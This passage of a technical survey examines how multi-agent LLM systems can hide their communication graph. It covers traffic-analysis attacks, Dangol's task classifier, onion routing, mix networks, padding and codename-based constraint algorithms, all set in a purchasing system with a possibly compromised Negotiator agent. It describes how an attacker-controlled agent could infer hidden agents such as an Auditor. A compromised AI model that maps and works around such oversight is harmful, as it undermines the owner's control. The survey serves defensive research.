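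**Separate fine-tuned models** are another option. Fine-tuning, which is additional training that adapts a model to a task, would give each agent its own private version, so the Negotiator's copy would no longer exactly match its peers' models. Nobody appears to have tested how well this hides agents from each other. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that fine-tuned variants often produce text with overlapping statistical signatures. This overlap would make it harder to tell which variant wrote a message, but it could still let the Negotiator's version imitate a peer quite well.

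**Keeping role prompts out of shared training data** prevents a leak that fine-tuning can cause. If the owner trains one model on the records of all six agents, the Negotiator's weights may retain traces of the Auditor's instructions and messages. The owner can instead put each agent's instructions only in that agent's prompt and train each agent only on its own records. This defence also seems to be untested for agents, but Desai and colleagues' experiments on identifying human authors show why it could matter. Claude Opus 5.5 named the author of 92% of stories by writers it rated as very familiar, but of fewer than 2% of texts by writers it rated as completely unknown. They link this difference to how much of a writer's work the model probably saw in training. Even with this defence, an attacker could still guess what an auditor's instructions are likely to contain.

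**Isolated storage and networks** keep a compromised agent from learning about the system's structure through shared files, logs and package stores. The isolation has to cover names, timestamps and error messages as well as the contents of files. No published experiment seems to measure how much of a system's structure this hides. The isolation also can't be complete, because the Negotiator and Legal agents still need somewhere to exchange drafts.

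## Traffic and discovery records, and anonymous transport

The purchasing agents could keep separate files and caches and still reveal their structure through the network, because every message needs an address. Dangol writes what encryption leaves visible of a message *m* as

obs(*m*) = (src, dst, *t*, ℓ, *d*)

Even strong encryption leaves the source, destination, time, length and direction of traffic visible. Anyone who records these details can draw the communication graph without decrypting anything. SLIM, a newer messaging protocol for agents, prevents intermediate servers from reading messages, but it still sends each message to a long-lived name.

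An attacker who controls the Negotiator needs a second source of data, such as a recording of the company's network traffic or a registry's logs, to see the traces other agents leave.

### What one A2A task leaves behind

Suppose Legal has approved a contract and uses A2A to ask Payment to pay the deposit. Payment sits behind a relay, a rented server that passes messages on. *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes such relays for another agent protocol. These relays save the owner money and cannot decrypt the messages they forward.

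Legal first needs Payment's Agent Card. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) lists three possible sources for the card's address: a well-known path, a registry, or a preconfigured setting. If Legal queries a registry, the registry can log both the request and the card it returns.

Legal then sends the request. By default, as Ghumare explains, this call stays open until the task finishes or needs more input, so an observer can tell from its duration how long Payment worked. Legal can also ask for an immediate reply and follow the task separately. If it polls, an observer sees small requests at regular intervals. If it opens a stream, the observer sees a burst of data whenever something happens. If it registers an address for notifications, Payment opens a new connection to that address, which reveals the address too.

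| Step | Network observer | Relay | Registry | Legal and Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Legal contacts the registry | nothing, unless it also serves the card | Legal looked for an agent that pays, and found Payment | Legal reads the card |
| Request | both addresses, the time and the size | the same, for everything it forwards | nothing | the full request and the task's identifier |
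| Updates | their rhythm and sizes, and any notification address | the same | nothing | each change in the task's state |
| Completion | the last burst, and the total time and volume | the same | nothing | the receipt |

The Negotiator is not in the table because it has no part in this task. Its only information is that it sent Legal a draft and got an approval.

### Combining two sets of records

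Suppose somebody records the traffic on the company's network for a week. If each agent has its own address and uses all its links that week, the recording shows the true shape of the graph, with six addresses and six links. It doesn't show the agents' roles, so there are 6! = 720 ways to match roles to addresses. Without the recording, the Negotiator still has 1,024 possible graphs.

Together they narrow the possibilities to 3! = 6 graphs, because the Negotiator knows its own address and those of the Planner and Legal, which leaves only three roles to match to addresses. If the attacker also guesses, as before, that the Researcher deals only with the Planner and the Auditor only with Payment, only the true graph remains.

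An attacker can also make the Negotiator send Legal a draft at a chosen moment and then check which address Legal contacts next. Repeating this would separate Legal's reactions to the draft from its other work.

A relay's records cover only the links it serves. A registry's log contains roles, so if the agents look each other up by name, the log alone could reveal most of the graph. But a lookup doesn't prove that two agents went on to work together, and agents the owner configured in advance leave no lookups.

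In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) measured how much each additional agent's traffic helps an attacker identify a team's task. They recorded only the encrypted traffic between agents and their language model, in teams of two to five agents, and trained a classifier to choose among ten types of task, such as bargaining or contract analysis. With one agent's traffic, the classifier was right 66.5% of the time for teams connected in a complete graph and 78.0% of the time for teams connected in a star. With traffic from up to four agents, its accuracy rose to 84.3% and 85.9%, respectively.

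They did not try to infer the graph. However, a classifier trained on one of the two shapes was right only 52% of the time on the other, compared with 83% on its own. The shape clearly affects the traffic, so an attacker could probably train a classifier to recognise it. (All the agents ran the same small model on one server, and the paper gives two different numbers of recorded runs, 2,838 and 3,970.)

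### Recognising a task from its traffic

Dangol's study is a single-author preprint from June 2026, with public code and data. It tests whether an observer can use obs(*m*) alone to tell what type of task a group of agents is working on.

The main corpus contains 270 workflows, covering nine types of task with three combinations of agents for each type. In each workflow, an orchestrator passed work to official A2A sample agents, which ran unmodified on OpenAI and Gemini models. Dangol trained a classifier on part of the corpus and tested it on the rest. The classifier's input included addresses but no role names. Dangol deliberately left the classifier untuned and does not say what kind it was.

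| Data | Types of task | Chance | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| real sample agents | 9 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| generated workflows, with times and sizes measured over a live A2A connection | 6 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| simulated workflows | 8 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| constructed workflows over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools | 5 | 0.20 | 0.99 |

The result of 0.67, six times chance, is the most realistic because the other workflows are cleaner than real ones. An observer can also get this result before a workflow ends. On the real agents, the classifier was right 37% of the time after three-tenths of a workflow and reached its full accuracy after four-tenths.

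However, when Dangol removed one combination of agents from the training data and tested the classifier on that combination, accuracy fell to 0.18. All its correct answers came from two of the nine types. The classifier had learned to recognise particular recurring workflows, and could not work out the purpose of an unfamiliar one. An observer who has watched the company buy chairs fifty times might recognise the next order, but would learn little from its first attempt to lease a building.

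The corpus also provides little evidence about discovering links, because all its agents sit behind one orchestrator and the observer sees the addresses directly. The classifier adds information about what the traffic means.

This kind of classifier could still help fill in the roles missing from a recording. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used the encrypted traffic between users and agents to identify which of 50 agents was in use, with an F1 of 0.866. Searching the web, drawing a diagram and running code each produced a different pattern of bursts and pauses in the traffic. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that such an observer needs a place on the network path and a model trained for each agent and provider, and that the resulting identification is only probable.

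Agent workflows don't seem unusually easy to recognise. Dangol ran the same test on microservices, the small programs that make up many large web services. Using the same set of features, the classifier recognised 92% of microservice workflows and 66% of agent workflows. After a tenth of the workflow, the figures were 87% and 37%. Dangol argues that agents face different observers, because microservices usually run inside one company, which can already see everything they do, while agents may contact each other across companies and over public networks.

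An attacker with access to one or a few hosting providers may be able to watch much of that traffic without tapping many separate networks. Dangol collected 1,424 distinct server addresses from the public MCP registry and looked up who hosts them. Cloudflare fronts 42% of them, and Cloudflare, Amazon and Google together front 75%. These are MCP servers rather than A2A agents, and each provider sees only the traffic to the servers behind it.

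### The value of an early guess

Recognising a workflow matters more if the attacker can act before it finishes. Suppose a rival wants to interfere with one type of purchase but can act on only a limited number of workflows. Dangol's capture ratio measures how much the metadata helps in choosing them:

κ = (*J*_metadata − *J*_blind) / (*J*_perfect − *J*_blind)

Each *J* is the number of wanted workflows among those the attacker chooses using metadata, at random or with perfect knowledge. A κ of 0 means the metadata does not help the attacker, and a κ of 1 means it is as good as perfect knowledge.

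For example, if 30 of 270 workflows are of the wanted type and the attacker may choose 30, random choice finds 3.3 of the wanted workflows on average and perfect knowledge finds all 30. Dangol measured a κ of 0.63 on the real agents, which corresponds to finding about 20 of the 30. After only the first fifth of each workflow, κ was 0.41, which corresponds to about 14 of the 30.

When the number of choices equals the number of wanted workflows, as in this example, the formula simplifies to

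κ = (precision − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

where precision is measured over the attacker's choices and *p* is the share of workflows that are of the wanted type. A defence can therefore stop an attacker from picking good targets while leaving many workflows recognisable. In one of Dangol's live tests, padding and changing addresses left 37.5% of workflows recognisable, against 16.7% by chance, but κ was only 0.02.

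Dangol also built a test in which an observer predicts an agent's next request from the opening of its workflow and makes that request first. In three scenarios of 100 rounds each, the observer won nearly every valuable round. With padding, it won 53%, 26% and 18%, about as often as it would by guessing blindly. The attack worked in real time, but Dangol had designed the openings to produce different traffic, so the near-perfect success rate doesn't carry over to ordinary agents.

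### Five properties of a private channel

Dangol lists five properties that would together keep the graph and the workflow private:

| Property | What it requires | In the purchasing system |
|---|---|---|
| Unlinkability | observers cannot tell that two exchanges involve the same agent | Legal appears under a new identifier each time |
| No central observer | no single party sees more than a small part of the graph | no one relay carries all six links |
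| Deniability | no record proves to others that an agent took part | a copied approval doesn't prove that Legal sent it |
| Metadata minimisation | times and sizes do not distinguish exchanges | a payment order looks like a request for a quote |
| Discovery privacy | a lookup reveals neither the skill sought nor the agent chosen | the registry cannot tell that Legal looked for Payment |

Deniability depends mostly on how agents prove who they are. If Legal signs its approvals, the Negotiator can show one to anybody as proof. If Legal and the Negotiator use a shared secret key instead, either of them could have produced the message, so a copy proves nothing to others. (An owner who needs to audit approvals may prefer the signature.)

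The other properties depend on how messages travel and how agents find each other.

### Onion routing and mix networks

The idea behind both methods goes back to a 1981 paper by David Chaum, which *Convolutional-Neural-Networks for Deanonymisation of I2P Traffic* (2026) calls the foundation of anonymous networks. The sender passes the message through several servers and wraps it in one layer of encryption for each. If Legal sends a message *m* to Payment through servers A, B and C, it sends A

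E_A(B, E_B(C, E_C(Payment, *m*)))

where E_A means encryption that only A can remove. A removes its layer and finds the address of B, B finds the address of C, and C finds the address of Payment. A knows that Legal sent something and C knows that Payment received something, but no server knows both. The message also looks different after each step, so an observer cannot follow it by its contents. (Legal encrypts *m* separately for Payment, so C cannot read it.)

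Tor, the best-known onion routing network, forwards traffic without deliberately delaying or shuffling it. Someone who watches both ends can therefore match a burst leaving Legal with a similar burst reaching Payment moments later.

Mix networks make this harder. *OmniSphinx* (Schadt, Coijanovic and colleagues, 2026) explains that each server, called a mix node, also delays messages and changes their order. If ten messages of equal size enter a node and leave in random order, an observer has a one in ten chance of picking Legal's. One honest node on the route is enough to hide who wrote to whom, even if the attacker runs the others and watches every connection. But that node needs other messages to mix with Legal's, and six purchasing agents on their own mix network might send so few that Legal's is often the only one there.

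Nym, a public mix network, lets the Legal agent attach a prepared, single-use return route to a message, so that the Payment agent can reply without learning where Legal is. *Hidden Services Protocol for Mixnets* (2026) warns that the current design of these return routes puts the anonymity of both sides at risk.

Agents could also communicate through relays without accounts or permanent names, as people do on the messaging system SimpleX. Each connection would use its own one-way message queues with their own identifiers, and the two agents would exchange the connection details outside the network. A relay could see when a queue is busy, but not that two queues belong to the same agent.

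With Oblivious HTTP, an existing internet standard, a relay knows who sent a request and a second server, the gateway, knows what it contains. This works only if the two do not share their records. Dangol rates these methods as follows:

| Method | Unlinkability | No central observer | Metadata minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary HTTPS | weak | weak | weak |
| Tor | weak if an agent reuses its address | strong | partial |
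| mix network, such as Nym | strong | strong | strong |
| SimpleX | strong | strong | partial |
| Oblivious HTTP | strong | partial | weak |

Dangol also measured some of them over a live A2A connection, again with six types of task and a chance level of 0.17:

| Transport | Tasks recognised | With fresh identifiers | Time per workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.26 s |
| Tor | 0.98 | 0.65 | 5.89 s |
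| Nym | 0.97 | 0.73 | 8.26 s |
| equal sizes and a fixed rhythm | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.62 s |

These poor results for Tor and Nym measure how well an observer at the edge of the network can recognise a task, not whether the observer can tell that Legal is talking to Payment, which is what the two networks are meant to hide. Nym may hide that link well even when the timing pattern of Legal's traffic reveals that a payment is under way.

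### Padding and cover traffic

Padding fills each message out to a whole number of fixed-size units. If every unit is 4,096 bytes, a 9,400-byte contract takes three units and a one-line approval takes one. Sending the units at fixed times also hides pauses. An observer can still count the units, and long workflows send more than short ones. Cover traffic hides the count by sending dummy units whenever there is nothing real to send.

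Dangol compared the cost of several defences against an observer who had trained on the protected traffic:

| Defence | Tasks recognised | Data sent, compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 | 1.0× |
| sizes rounded up to a power of two | 0.99 | 1.5× |
| bursts of dummy messages | 0.98 | 1.2× |
| equal sizes, fixed rhythm and fresh identifiers | 0.37 | 4.9× |
| constant cover traffic | 0.23 | 16.2× |
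| constant cover traffic and fresh identifiers | 0.17 | 16.2× |

The low-overhead defences did almost nothing, because sizes, times, counts and addresses each reveal much of the same information, and a defence that hides one leaves the others exposed. The classifier recognised every workflow from addresses alone, 84% from times alone, 68% from sizes alone, and 45% from only the order and number of messages.

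Sixteen times the data may be acceptable for six agents that exchange text, but the delay could be a bigger problem. When Dangol ran full cover traffic over Oblivious HTTP, workflows took about eleven times as long. The company might not need constant cover traffic, because the milder combination of equal sizes, a fixed rhythm and fresh identifiers reduced recognition to chance on the real-agent corpus.

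But a company would need to protect all its agents. The classifier still recognised 91% of tasks when half of the agents in a simulated network used the milder defence, and 79% when three-quarters did. A company can switch all its own agents at once, but it cannot make its suppliers do the same.

### Looking up an agent privately

Anonymous transport can hide who performs a lookup. The directory design in *Beyond DNS* (2025) lets a client fetch an agent's details through Tor or IPFS, a peer-to-peer file network, so that the host doesn't learn who asked, though the host may still learn which agent somebody asked about.

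Other designs change who receives the query. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025) spreads its index of skills over many machines, so each one can log only the queries it handles. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) uses a resolver that copies cards from trusted registries and searches its own copy. If the company ran the resolver, outside registries would not receive its agents' queries.

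Private information retrieval is a cryptographic method that hides the query even from the server that answers it. In a simple version, two servers hold the same four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Legal wants card 3:

1. Legal picks a random set of cards, say 1 and 4, and asks the first server for their XOR, a bit-by-bit combination that cancels out when applied twice.
2. It asks the second server for the XOR of the same set with card 3 added, so cards 1, 3 and 4.
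3. It combines the two answers. Cards 1 and 4 cancel out, and card 3 remains.

Each server receives only a random set, which is equally likely whichever card Legal is retrieving. The method fails if the servers compare the queries they receive, and each server must process a large part of the directory for every query.

All these methods protect the searching agent, even when it is the compromised Negotiator. A registry that cannot tell which card an agent is fetching cannot easily stop the Negotiator from fetching Payment's card. A complete local copy is worse if the Negotiator can read it, because it contains every card. *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026) discusses whether agents could register their skills but reveal their identity only after a match. It leaves this as an open problem because clients also want to verify an agent's claims.

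The purchasing agents always work with the same partners, so the company can avoid lookups. The A2A Project describes direct configuration, in which the owner gives a client the necessary card details in advance. Legal would get Payment's card, and the Negotiator would get only the Planner's and Legal's cards.

### What the Negotiator can still read

Anonymous transport hides the links between agents from people who watch the network, but it does not change the messages that the Negotiator receives and decrypts. WebWeaver's classifier would recognise Legal's writing over Nym as easily as over HTTPS. If Legal passed on messages from Payment, the attacker could still infer that the two were linked.

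The methods do remove some facts from the Negotiator's reach, particularly when its attacker also has a recording of the network:

| Method | What the Negotiator loses | What it can still use |
|---|---|---|
| onion routing at both ends | the hosts on which the Planner and Legal run | what they write |
| mix network | the link between Legal and Payment in the recording | any mention of Payment in Legal's messages |
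| fresh identifiers | a label that connects Legal's messages from one week to the next | Legal's style and the subject of the purchase |
| padding and cover traffic | signs in the recording that a purchase has reached payment | the timing of real messages on its own links |
| cards only for direct partners | the names and hosts of Payment and the Auditor | guesses about what a purchasing system needs |
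| shared keys instead of signatures | proof for others that Legal approved something | its own knowledge of the approval |

Cover traffic is weaker against the Negotiator than against an outsider, because the Negotiator can tell real messages from dummies on its own links. If Legal usually answers within five seconds but takes a minute for contracts above 10,000 euros, the attacker may suspect that Legal consults another agent about large sums. Legal could hide this by always taking a minute to answer, but that would delay every small purchase.

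## Codenames: hiding agents from one another in distributed problem solving

Some agents, such as those that only have to agree on compatible time slots, can exchange tables of numbers instead of prose, and a designer can check what each number reveals. Researchers studied such problems long before agents ran on language models, and Léauté and Faltings treated the existence of agents and the links between them as secrets in their own right.

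### The problem the agents solve

The problems with variables and constraints mentioned earlier are called distributed constraint satisfaction problems. Each variable has a short list of possible values, and constraints rule out some values or combinations. For example, one agent may be unable to meet before ten, or two agents may need different rooms. The agents look for a solution without sending all their constraints to a central server. In the closely related problem of distributed constraint optimisation, combinations have costs and the agents look for the lowest-cost solution.

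*Privacy Preserving Multi Agent Path Finding* (2026) describes privacy in distributed constraint optimisation as well studied. Most of this research protects the constraints, such as people's calendars, and some of it assumes that everybody knows the graph. Faltings, Léauté and Petcu (2008), in *Privacy Guarantees through Distributed Constraint Satisfaction*, also tried to protect the agents' identities and links. In the DPOP algorithm, agents learn the identities of some agents they have no link to. Faltings, Léauté and Petcu modified DPOP to create P-DPOP, which Léauté and Faltings later extended into a family of algorithms.

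DPOP was a good starting point because its agents can solve the problem while sending messages only to their neighbours. Its running time also doesn't depend on how hard the constraints are to satisfy. Trial-and-error search algorithms can take longer when the constraints are harder to satisfy, so an observer can infer from a long run that somebody's calendar is nearly full.

### Four agents in a ring

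The following example comes from Léauté and Faltings, without their fifth agent:

```
A --- B
|     |
D --- C
```

Each agent must choose red, blue or green, which could stand for three time slots. Neighbours must choose different colours, C cannot use blue, and D cannot use red. C initially knows only B and D. An attacker controls C and wants to find out about A.

The agents first elect one of themselves as the root of a tree. Each draws a large random number, and the agent with the highest number wins. If the agents simply passed on the highest number they had seen, C could tell from its arrival time how far away the winner was, as with the fraud warning in the simple broadcast. Each agent therefore starts by sending numbers lower than its own. If no two agents are more than φ links apart, it does this for a random number of rounds between φ and 2φ, and the election takes 3φ rounds. In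 the ring φ is 2, so the agents understate their numbers for two to four of the six rounds. Léauté and Faltings show that only the winner learns who won.

Suppose A wins. It sends a token to a random neighbour, B, which becomes its child. B passes the token to C, and C passes it to D. D tries its only other neighbour, A, which replies that it is already in the tree. The agents now form the chain A–B–C–D, with an extra link between D and A. C knows only that B is its parent and D is its child.

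Next, each agent tells its parent how well the agents below can do. D's choice depends on the colours of C and A, so D's message to C lists the number of constraints D would have to break in each case:

| C's colour | A is red | A is blue | A is green |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| blue | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| green | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For example, if C is blue and A is green, D has no valid colour left. In plain DPOP, C would receive this table and learn that A exists and has a link to D or to an agent below D.

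### The same message with codenames and masks

To prevent this, A uses its direct link to give D a codename, 928372, and replacement labels for the three colours. It also sends a large random number, or mask, for each colour. D replaces A's name and colours with the codename and labels, and adds the matching mask to every number in a column. C then receives this:

| C's colour | 928372 is α | 928372 is β | 928372 is γ |
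|---|---|---|---|
| red | 620961 | 983655 | 534687 |
| blue | 620961 | 983655 | 534688 |
| green | 620961 | 983656 | 534687 |

(The columns are still in their original order here. In a real run, A would also tell D how to shuffle them.)

C can work with this table without removing the masks, because adding the same number *k* to two costs doesn't change which is lower:

min(*a* + *k*, *b* + *k*) = min(*a*, *b*) + *k*

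C adds its own constraints, finds its best colour for each case, and sends the resulting table to B. B does the same and sends its result to A, which recognises the codename and subtracts the masks. In this example, any colour works for A. If A picks red, the agents can then pass their choices down the tree, still under codenames, with B choosing blue, C red and D blue.

The attacker can still infer a few things from what C receives:

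- An agent above C has a link to an agent below C, so C is part of a ring. The definition of topology privacy allows this.
- If 928372 is β, green costs one more than red or blue. C cannot initially tell whether red and blue cause no conflicts or just fewer.
- After the choices come down, C knows that 928372 took α and that red works for C. The number 620961 must therefore stand for zero conflicts, so blue and green would have suited the agents below C just as well.

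C does not learn that 928372 is A or which colour α stands for.

### One codename or several

In P-DPOP, an agent gives all its neighbours the same codename for its variable. B would therefore recognise 928372 in the table from C and learn that A has another neighbour somewhere below C. C would notice that 928372 is not B's codename and infer that there must be another variable further up.

P-DPOP+ prevents both inferences by using a different codename for each neighbour. C cannot tell whether 928372 is B, in which case the ring has three members, or an agent that C has never heard of.

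Suppose the Planner is the root in the purchasing system, the Negotiator is its child and Legal is the Negotiator's child. With P-DPOP, the Negotiator would recognise the Planner's codename in Legal's table and learn that the Planner has a link to Legal or to an agent below Legal. P-DPOP+ would hide this. Payment and the Auditor would not appear in Legal's table in either version, because Legal combines their costs with its own before sending the table.

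The extra codenames make the tables larger, because the same variable can appear several times under different names. With three colours, a table that depends on *k* codenames has 3^*k* entries. That is 9 entries for two codenames, 59,049 for ten and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

### Changing the root and encrypting the costs

In both versions, C learns which colour B chose. P^(3/2)-DPOP hides the final choices even from neighbours by leaving out the messages that carry them down the tree. In each run, only the root learns its own colour. It keeps that colour, and the agents choose another root and repeat the calculation with new codenames and masks until every variable has been the root once.

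The agents choose the next root secretly, using an encrypted list for each agent with one marked position. All the agents shuffle every list in the same way, though none knows the full shuffle. They then decrypt one position at a time, and the agent that finds its mark becomes the root.

P²-DPOP also replaces the masks with ElGamal encryption, a public-key method. Each agent *i* keeps a secret number *x*_i and publishes *g*^(*x*_i), where *g* is a public number. The product of the published numbers is a joint key *y*. To encrypt a value *m*, an agent chooses a random *r* and calculates, modulo a large prime,

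E(*m*) = (*m* · *y*^*r*, *g*^*r*)

All the agents must cooperate to decrypt a value. The agents encode "false" as 1 and "true" as another number. Multiplying two encrypted values gives an encryption of their product, which is 1 only if both values were false. An agent can therefore calculate whether at least one of its colours works without learning which.

An agent with two children would need to calculate whether two encrypted values are both true, which agents cannot do. P²-DPOP therefore arranges the variables in a line, so each has at most one child. If two consecutive agents in the line are not neighbours, other agents in the tree pass messages between them.

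### What each version protects

Léauté and Faltings also define constraint privacy, which hides the details of other agents' constraints, and decision privacy, which hides the values they end up with. They compare their algorithms with MPC-DisCSP4, an earlier method that splits each agent's data into secret shares:

| Algorithm | Agent privacy | Topology privacy | Constraint privacy | Decision privacy |
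|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-DPOP and P-DPOP+ | full | partial | partial | partial |
| P^(3/2)-DPOP, with or without the plus | full | partial | partial | full |
| P²-DPOP, with or without the plus | full | partial | full | full |
| MPC-DisCSP4 | none | partial | partial | partial |

The term "full agent privacy" overstates the protection, because the algorithms hide an agent's identity better than its existence. Faltings and colleagues originally defined it as hiding other agents' identities. The later definition also covers their existence, but the proofs mainly show that no message identifies an agent that isn't a neighbour. P^(3/2)-DPOP and P²-DPOP reveal the total number of variables. If C knows that every agent has one variable, it can infer from the total that there are four agents and conclude that one is hidden.

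### Why topology privacy is only partial

Several steps leak facts about the graph:

| Step | What an agent may learn | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| electing the root | a limit on how far apart agents can be, that a neighbour has another neighbour, and limits on the length of a ring | all six P-DPOP versions |
| sending tables up the tree | a minimum number of variables | all six P-DPOP versions |
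| reusing one codename | that a particular neighbour has another neighbour below a certain child | the versions without the plus |
| numbering variables and changing the root | the exact number of variables, and that another branch exists | P^(3/2)-DPOP and P²-DPOP |

The election leaks information because the agents must eventually stop understating their numbers. If C receives a new number from B after that, the number must have come from another agent.

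The tables leak information about the graph because their shape depends on it. If D's table contains two unfamiliar codenames, either there are at least two variables above C or there are at least two below it. D could hide this by adding dummy codenames, but each one would triple the size of the table. The next section covers protocols that give stronger privacy guarantees for the graph.

### How long the algorithms take

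Léauté and Faltings simulated the agents on a 2.2 GHz dual-core computer. They estimated how long each run would take if every agent had its own machine, ignoring network delays, and stopped runs after ten minutes. The results below are for three-colour problems in which each agent had one variable and about 40% of the possible links existed:

| Algorithm | Run time with 3 to 10 agents | Size limits and larger tests |
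|---|---|---|
| P-DPOP | about the same as DPOP | median under 30 seconds with 22 agents |
| P-DPOP+ | similar to P-DPOP up to 7 agents, then longer | could not handle more than 12 agents |
| P^(3/2)-DPOP, with or without the plus | about 10 to 1,000 times as long as P-DPOP | no specific limit reported |
| P²-DPOP+ | at least 10 times as long as P-DPOP | timed out with 10 agents |
| MPC-DisCSP4 | at least 10 times as long as P-DPOP | timed out with more than 6 agents |

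With 12 to 22 agents, P-DPOP took 10 to 100 times as long as DPOP.

The type of problem matters as well as its size. In a test with eight time slots and two participants per meeting, P²-DPOP could schedule at most four meetings. When the agents were players in a game whose graph was a tree, P-DPOP+ was almost as fast as DPOP because the tables stayed small. The purchasing system has six agents and a single ring, so P-DPOP+ should be fast enough for it.

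Newer computers would speed up all of these algorithms. But the encrypted versions used 512-bit keys, which are too short to be secure today, and longer keys would cancel out some of the speedup.

### What breaks when agents write free text

The proofs assume semi-honest agents that do not pool information. If the attacker controls D as well as C, D's records show that 928372 is A. An active attacker could also claim an extremely high number in the election to make C the root. Léauté and Faltings leave to future work the problem of checking, without decrypting agents' messages, that the agents follow the protocol.

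Codenames alone would not give agents driven by language models the privacy that P-DPOP provides, because these agents can write free text instead of messages in a fixed format. *Terrarium* (2025) uses distributed constraint optimisation to test the security of agents that communicate this way, and *Distributed Multi-Agent Coordination Using Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) explores agents that negotiate in natural language.

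The proof of agent privacy checks each part of a message and shows that no part can identify an agent that isn't a neighbour. Nobody can check free text this way. If Legal writes "928372 has to inspect every payment", the sentence reveals the Auditor's job even though the codename hides its name. The masks don't work on text either, since C cannot reason about a sentence while a random number hides its meaning. The length of a reply and the time it takes may also depend on what the agent is discussing, which would undermine one of the reasons for choosing DPOP.

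A designer could keep free text out of the messages. Each agent's language model would turn its instructions into a list of acceptable values, and an ordinary program would run P-DPOP+ on those lists. This could work for choosing a delivery date, and WebWeaver's classifier would have no prose to analyse. But it would not work for negotiating a contract, because the Negotiator and Legal cannot list every possible wording.

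## Topology-hiding computation

Topology-hiding computation can close the leaks that P-DPOP leaves open when the agents' inputs are short and have a fixed format. Each agent learns nothing about the graph except its own links and whatever it can infer from the result. The agents can compute any function this way, but answering even one yes-or-no question can take more than a hundred thousand rounds of messages.

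### Computing a joint result from private inputs

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from private inputs without revealing anything else about those inputs. Suppose the Planner, the Negotiator and Legal need to calculate their total spending. Each splits its figure into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one part and gives one to each of the others. Each then announces the sum of the three parts it holds. The three announced sums add up to the total, but reveal nothing else about the individual figures. The additions wrap around at some large number, like hours on a clock, so the parts can be completely random. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to compute any function under similar conditions.

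Moran and colleagues point out that nearly all work on secure multiparty computation assumes that every party can send messages to every other. On an incomplete network, some messages have to pass through other parties, and their routes and arrival times can reveal how the network is connected. Topology-hiding computation therefore has to hide these connections as well as the parties' inputs.

The main building block is a broadcast that hides the graph. Each agent can use it to publish an encryption key. To send a private message, an agent encrypts it with the recipient's key and broadcasts the result. This gives every pair of agents a private channel, so they can run any ordinary secure computation.

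### From small networks to every network

The 2015 protocol by Moran and colleagues builds on the simple broadcast described earlier, in which agents pass on a 1 as soon as they receive it. The protocol hides the bit from every agent until after the last round. Each agent and its neighbours form a neighbourhood with its own public key, and they split the matching secret key so that decrypting requires all of them. In each round, the neighbourhood runs a small secure computation that decrypts the incoming bits, combines them and encrypts the result for the neighbourhoods around it.

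The agent at the centre of a neighbourhood relays messages between its neighbours. It also adds fake neighbours up to a fixed maximum, so the real ones cannot count each other.

This protocol fails if the attacker controls a whole neighbourhood. The Auditor's neighbourhood, for example, contains only itself and Payment. Moran and colleagues can protect larger groups by running each agent's part of the protocol as another secure computation among its neighbours and repeating this several times, but each repetition multiplies the work. Against an attacker who may control any group of agents, the method is practical only if the longest distance between two agents in the graph grows very slowly with the number of agents, as it does in a binary tree but not in a chain.

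*Topology-hiding computation beyond logarithmic diameter*, by Akavia and Moran, showed how to hide the topology of some graphs with longer distances between agents, including chains and rings. In 2017, Akavia and colleagues extended this to every connected graph, against an attacker who controls any number of semi-honest agents.

The protocol relies on either the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption (DDH) or the quadratic residuosity assumption, both of which are standard. DDH, which also underlies ElGamal encryption, is the assumption that someone who sees *g*^*a* and *g*^*b* cannot tell *g*^(*ab*) from a random number. Quadratic residuosity concerns square numbers modulo a product of two secret primes, and is less convenient here because the agents need a trusted party to give them that product.

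### A veto vote in the purchasing system

Suppose the six agents have to decide whether any of them objects to a supplier. Each votes 1 to object or 0 otherwise. The result is 1 if anybody objects, so the agents cannot tell one objection from five. The protocol works like this:

1. Every agent encrypts its vote separately for each of its links, using a new key pair each time. It sends the encrypted vote and the public key along the link. With six links, 12 of these encrypted ballots set off at once, one in each direction.
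2. In every later round, each agent receives one ballot from each neighbour. If its own vote is 0, it adds a layer of encryption to each ballot. If its vote is 1, it replaces the contents with a new encrypted 1, under a key that includes its own layer.
3. The agent sends the ballots out again, one along each link, matched at random. For example, Legal might send the Planner's ballot to Payment, the Negotiator's to the Planner and Payment's to the Negotiator. A ballot can also go straight back to the agent it came from.
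4. After a fixed number of rounds, *T*, the last holder of each ballot includes its own vote and sends the ballot back. Every agent has kept a record of its random matchings, so each ballot retraces its route and loses one layer at each stop.
5. The agent that started the ballot removes the last layer and reads the result.

Say that only the Auditor objects and that *T* is 5, much shorter than in the real protocol. One of the 12 ballots might travel like this:

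| Round | Recipient | What the recipient does | Vote inside | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | Researcher | encrypts its vote | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Planner | adds a layer | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | Legal | adds a layer | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | Payment | adds a layer | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | Auditor | replaces the vote and adds a layer | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | Payment | sends the ballot back | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | Auditor | removes its layer | 1 | 4 |
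| 7 | Payment | removes its layer | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | Legal | removes its layer | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | Planner | removes its layer | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | Researcher | removes its layer and reads the vote | 1 | 0 |

The layers work because of how ElGamal encryption combines keys. As in P²-DPOP, an encryption of *m* under the public key *y* is (*m* · *y*^*r*, *g*^*r*). An agent with a secret number *x* can multiply the first part by (*g*^*r*)^*x*, which gives

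(*m* · *y*^*r* · *g*^(*rx*), *g*^*r*) = (*m* · (*y* · *g*^*x*)^*r*, *g*^*r*)

This is an encryption of the same *m* under the product of the two public keys. The agent removes the layer by dividing by the same number.

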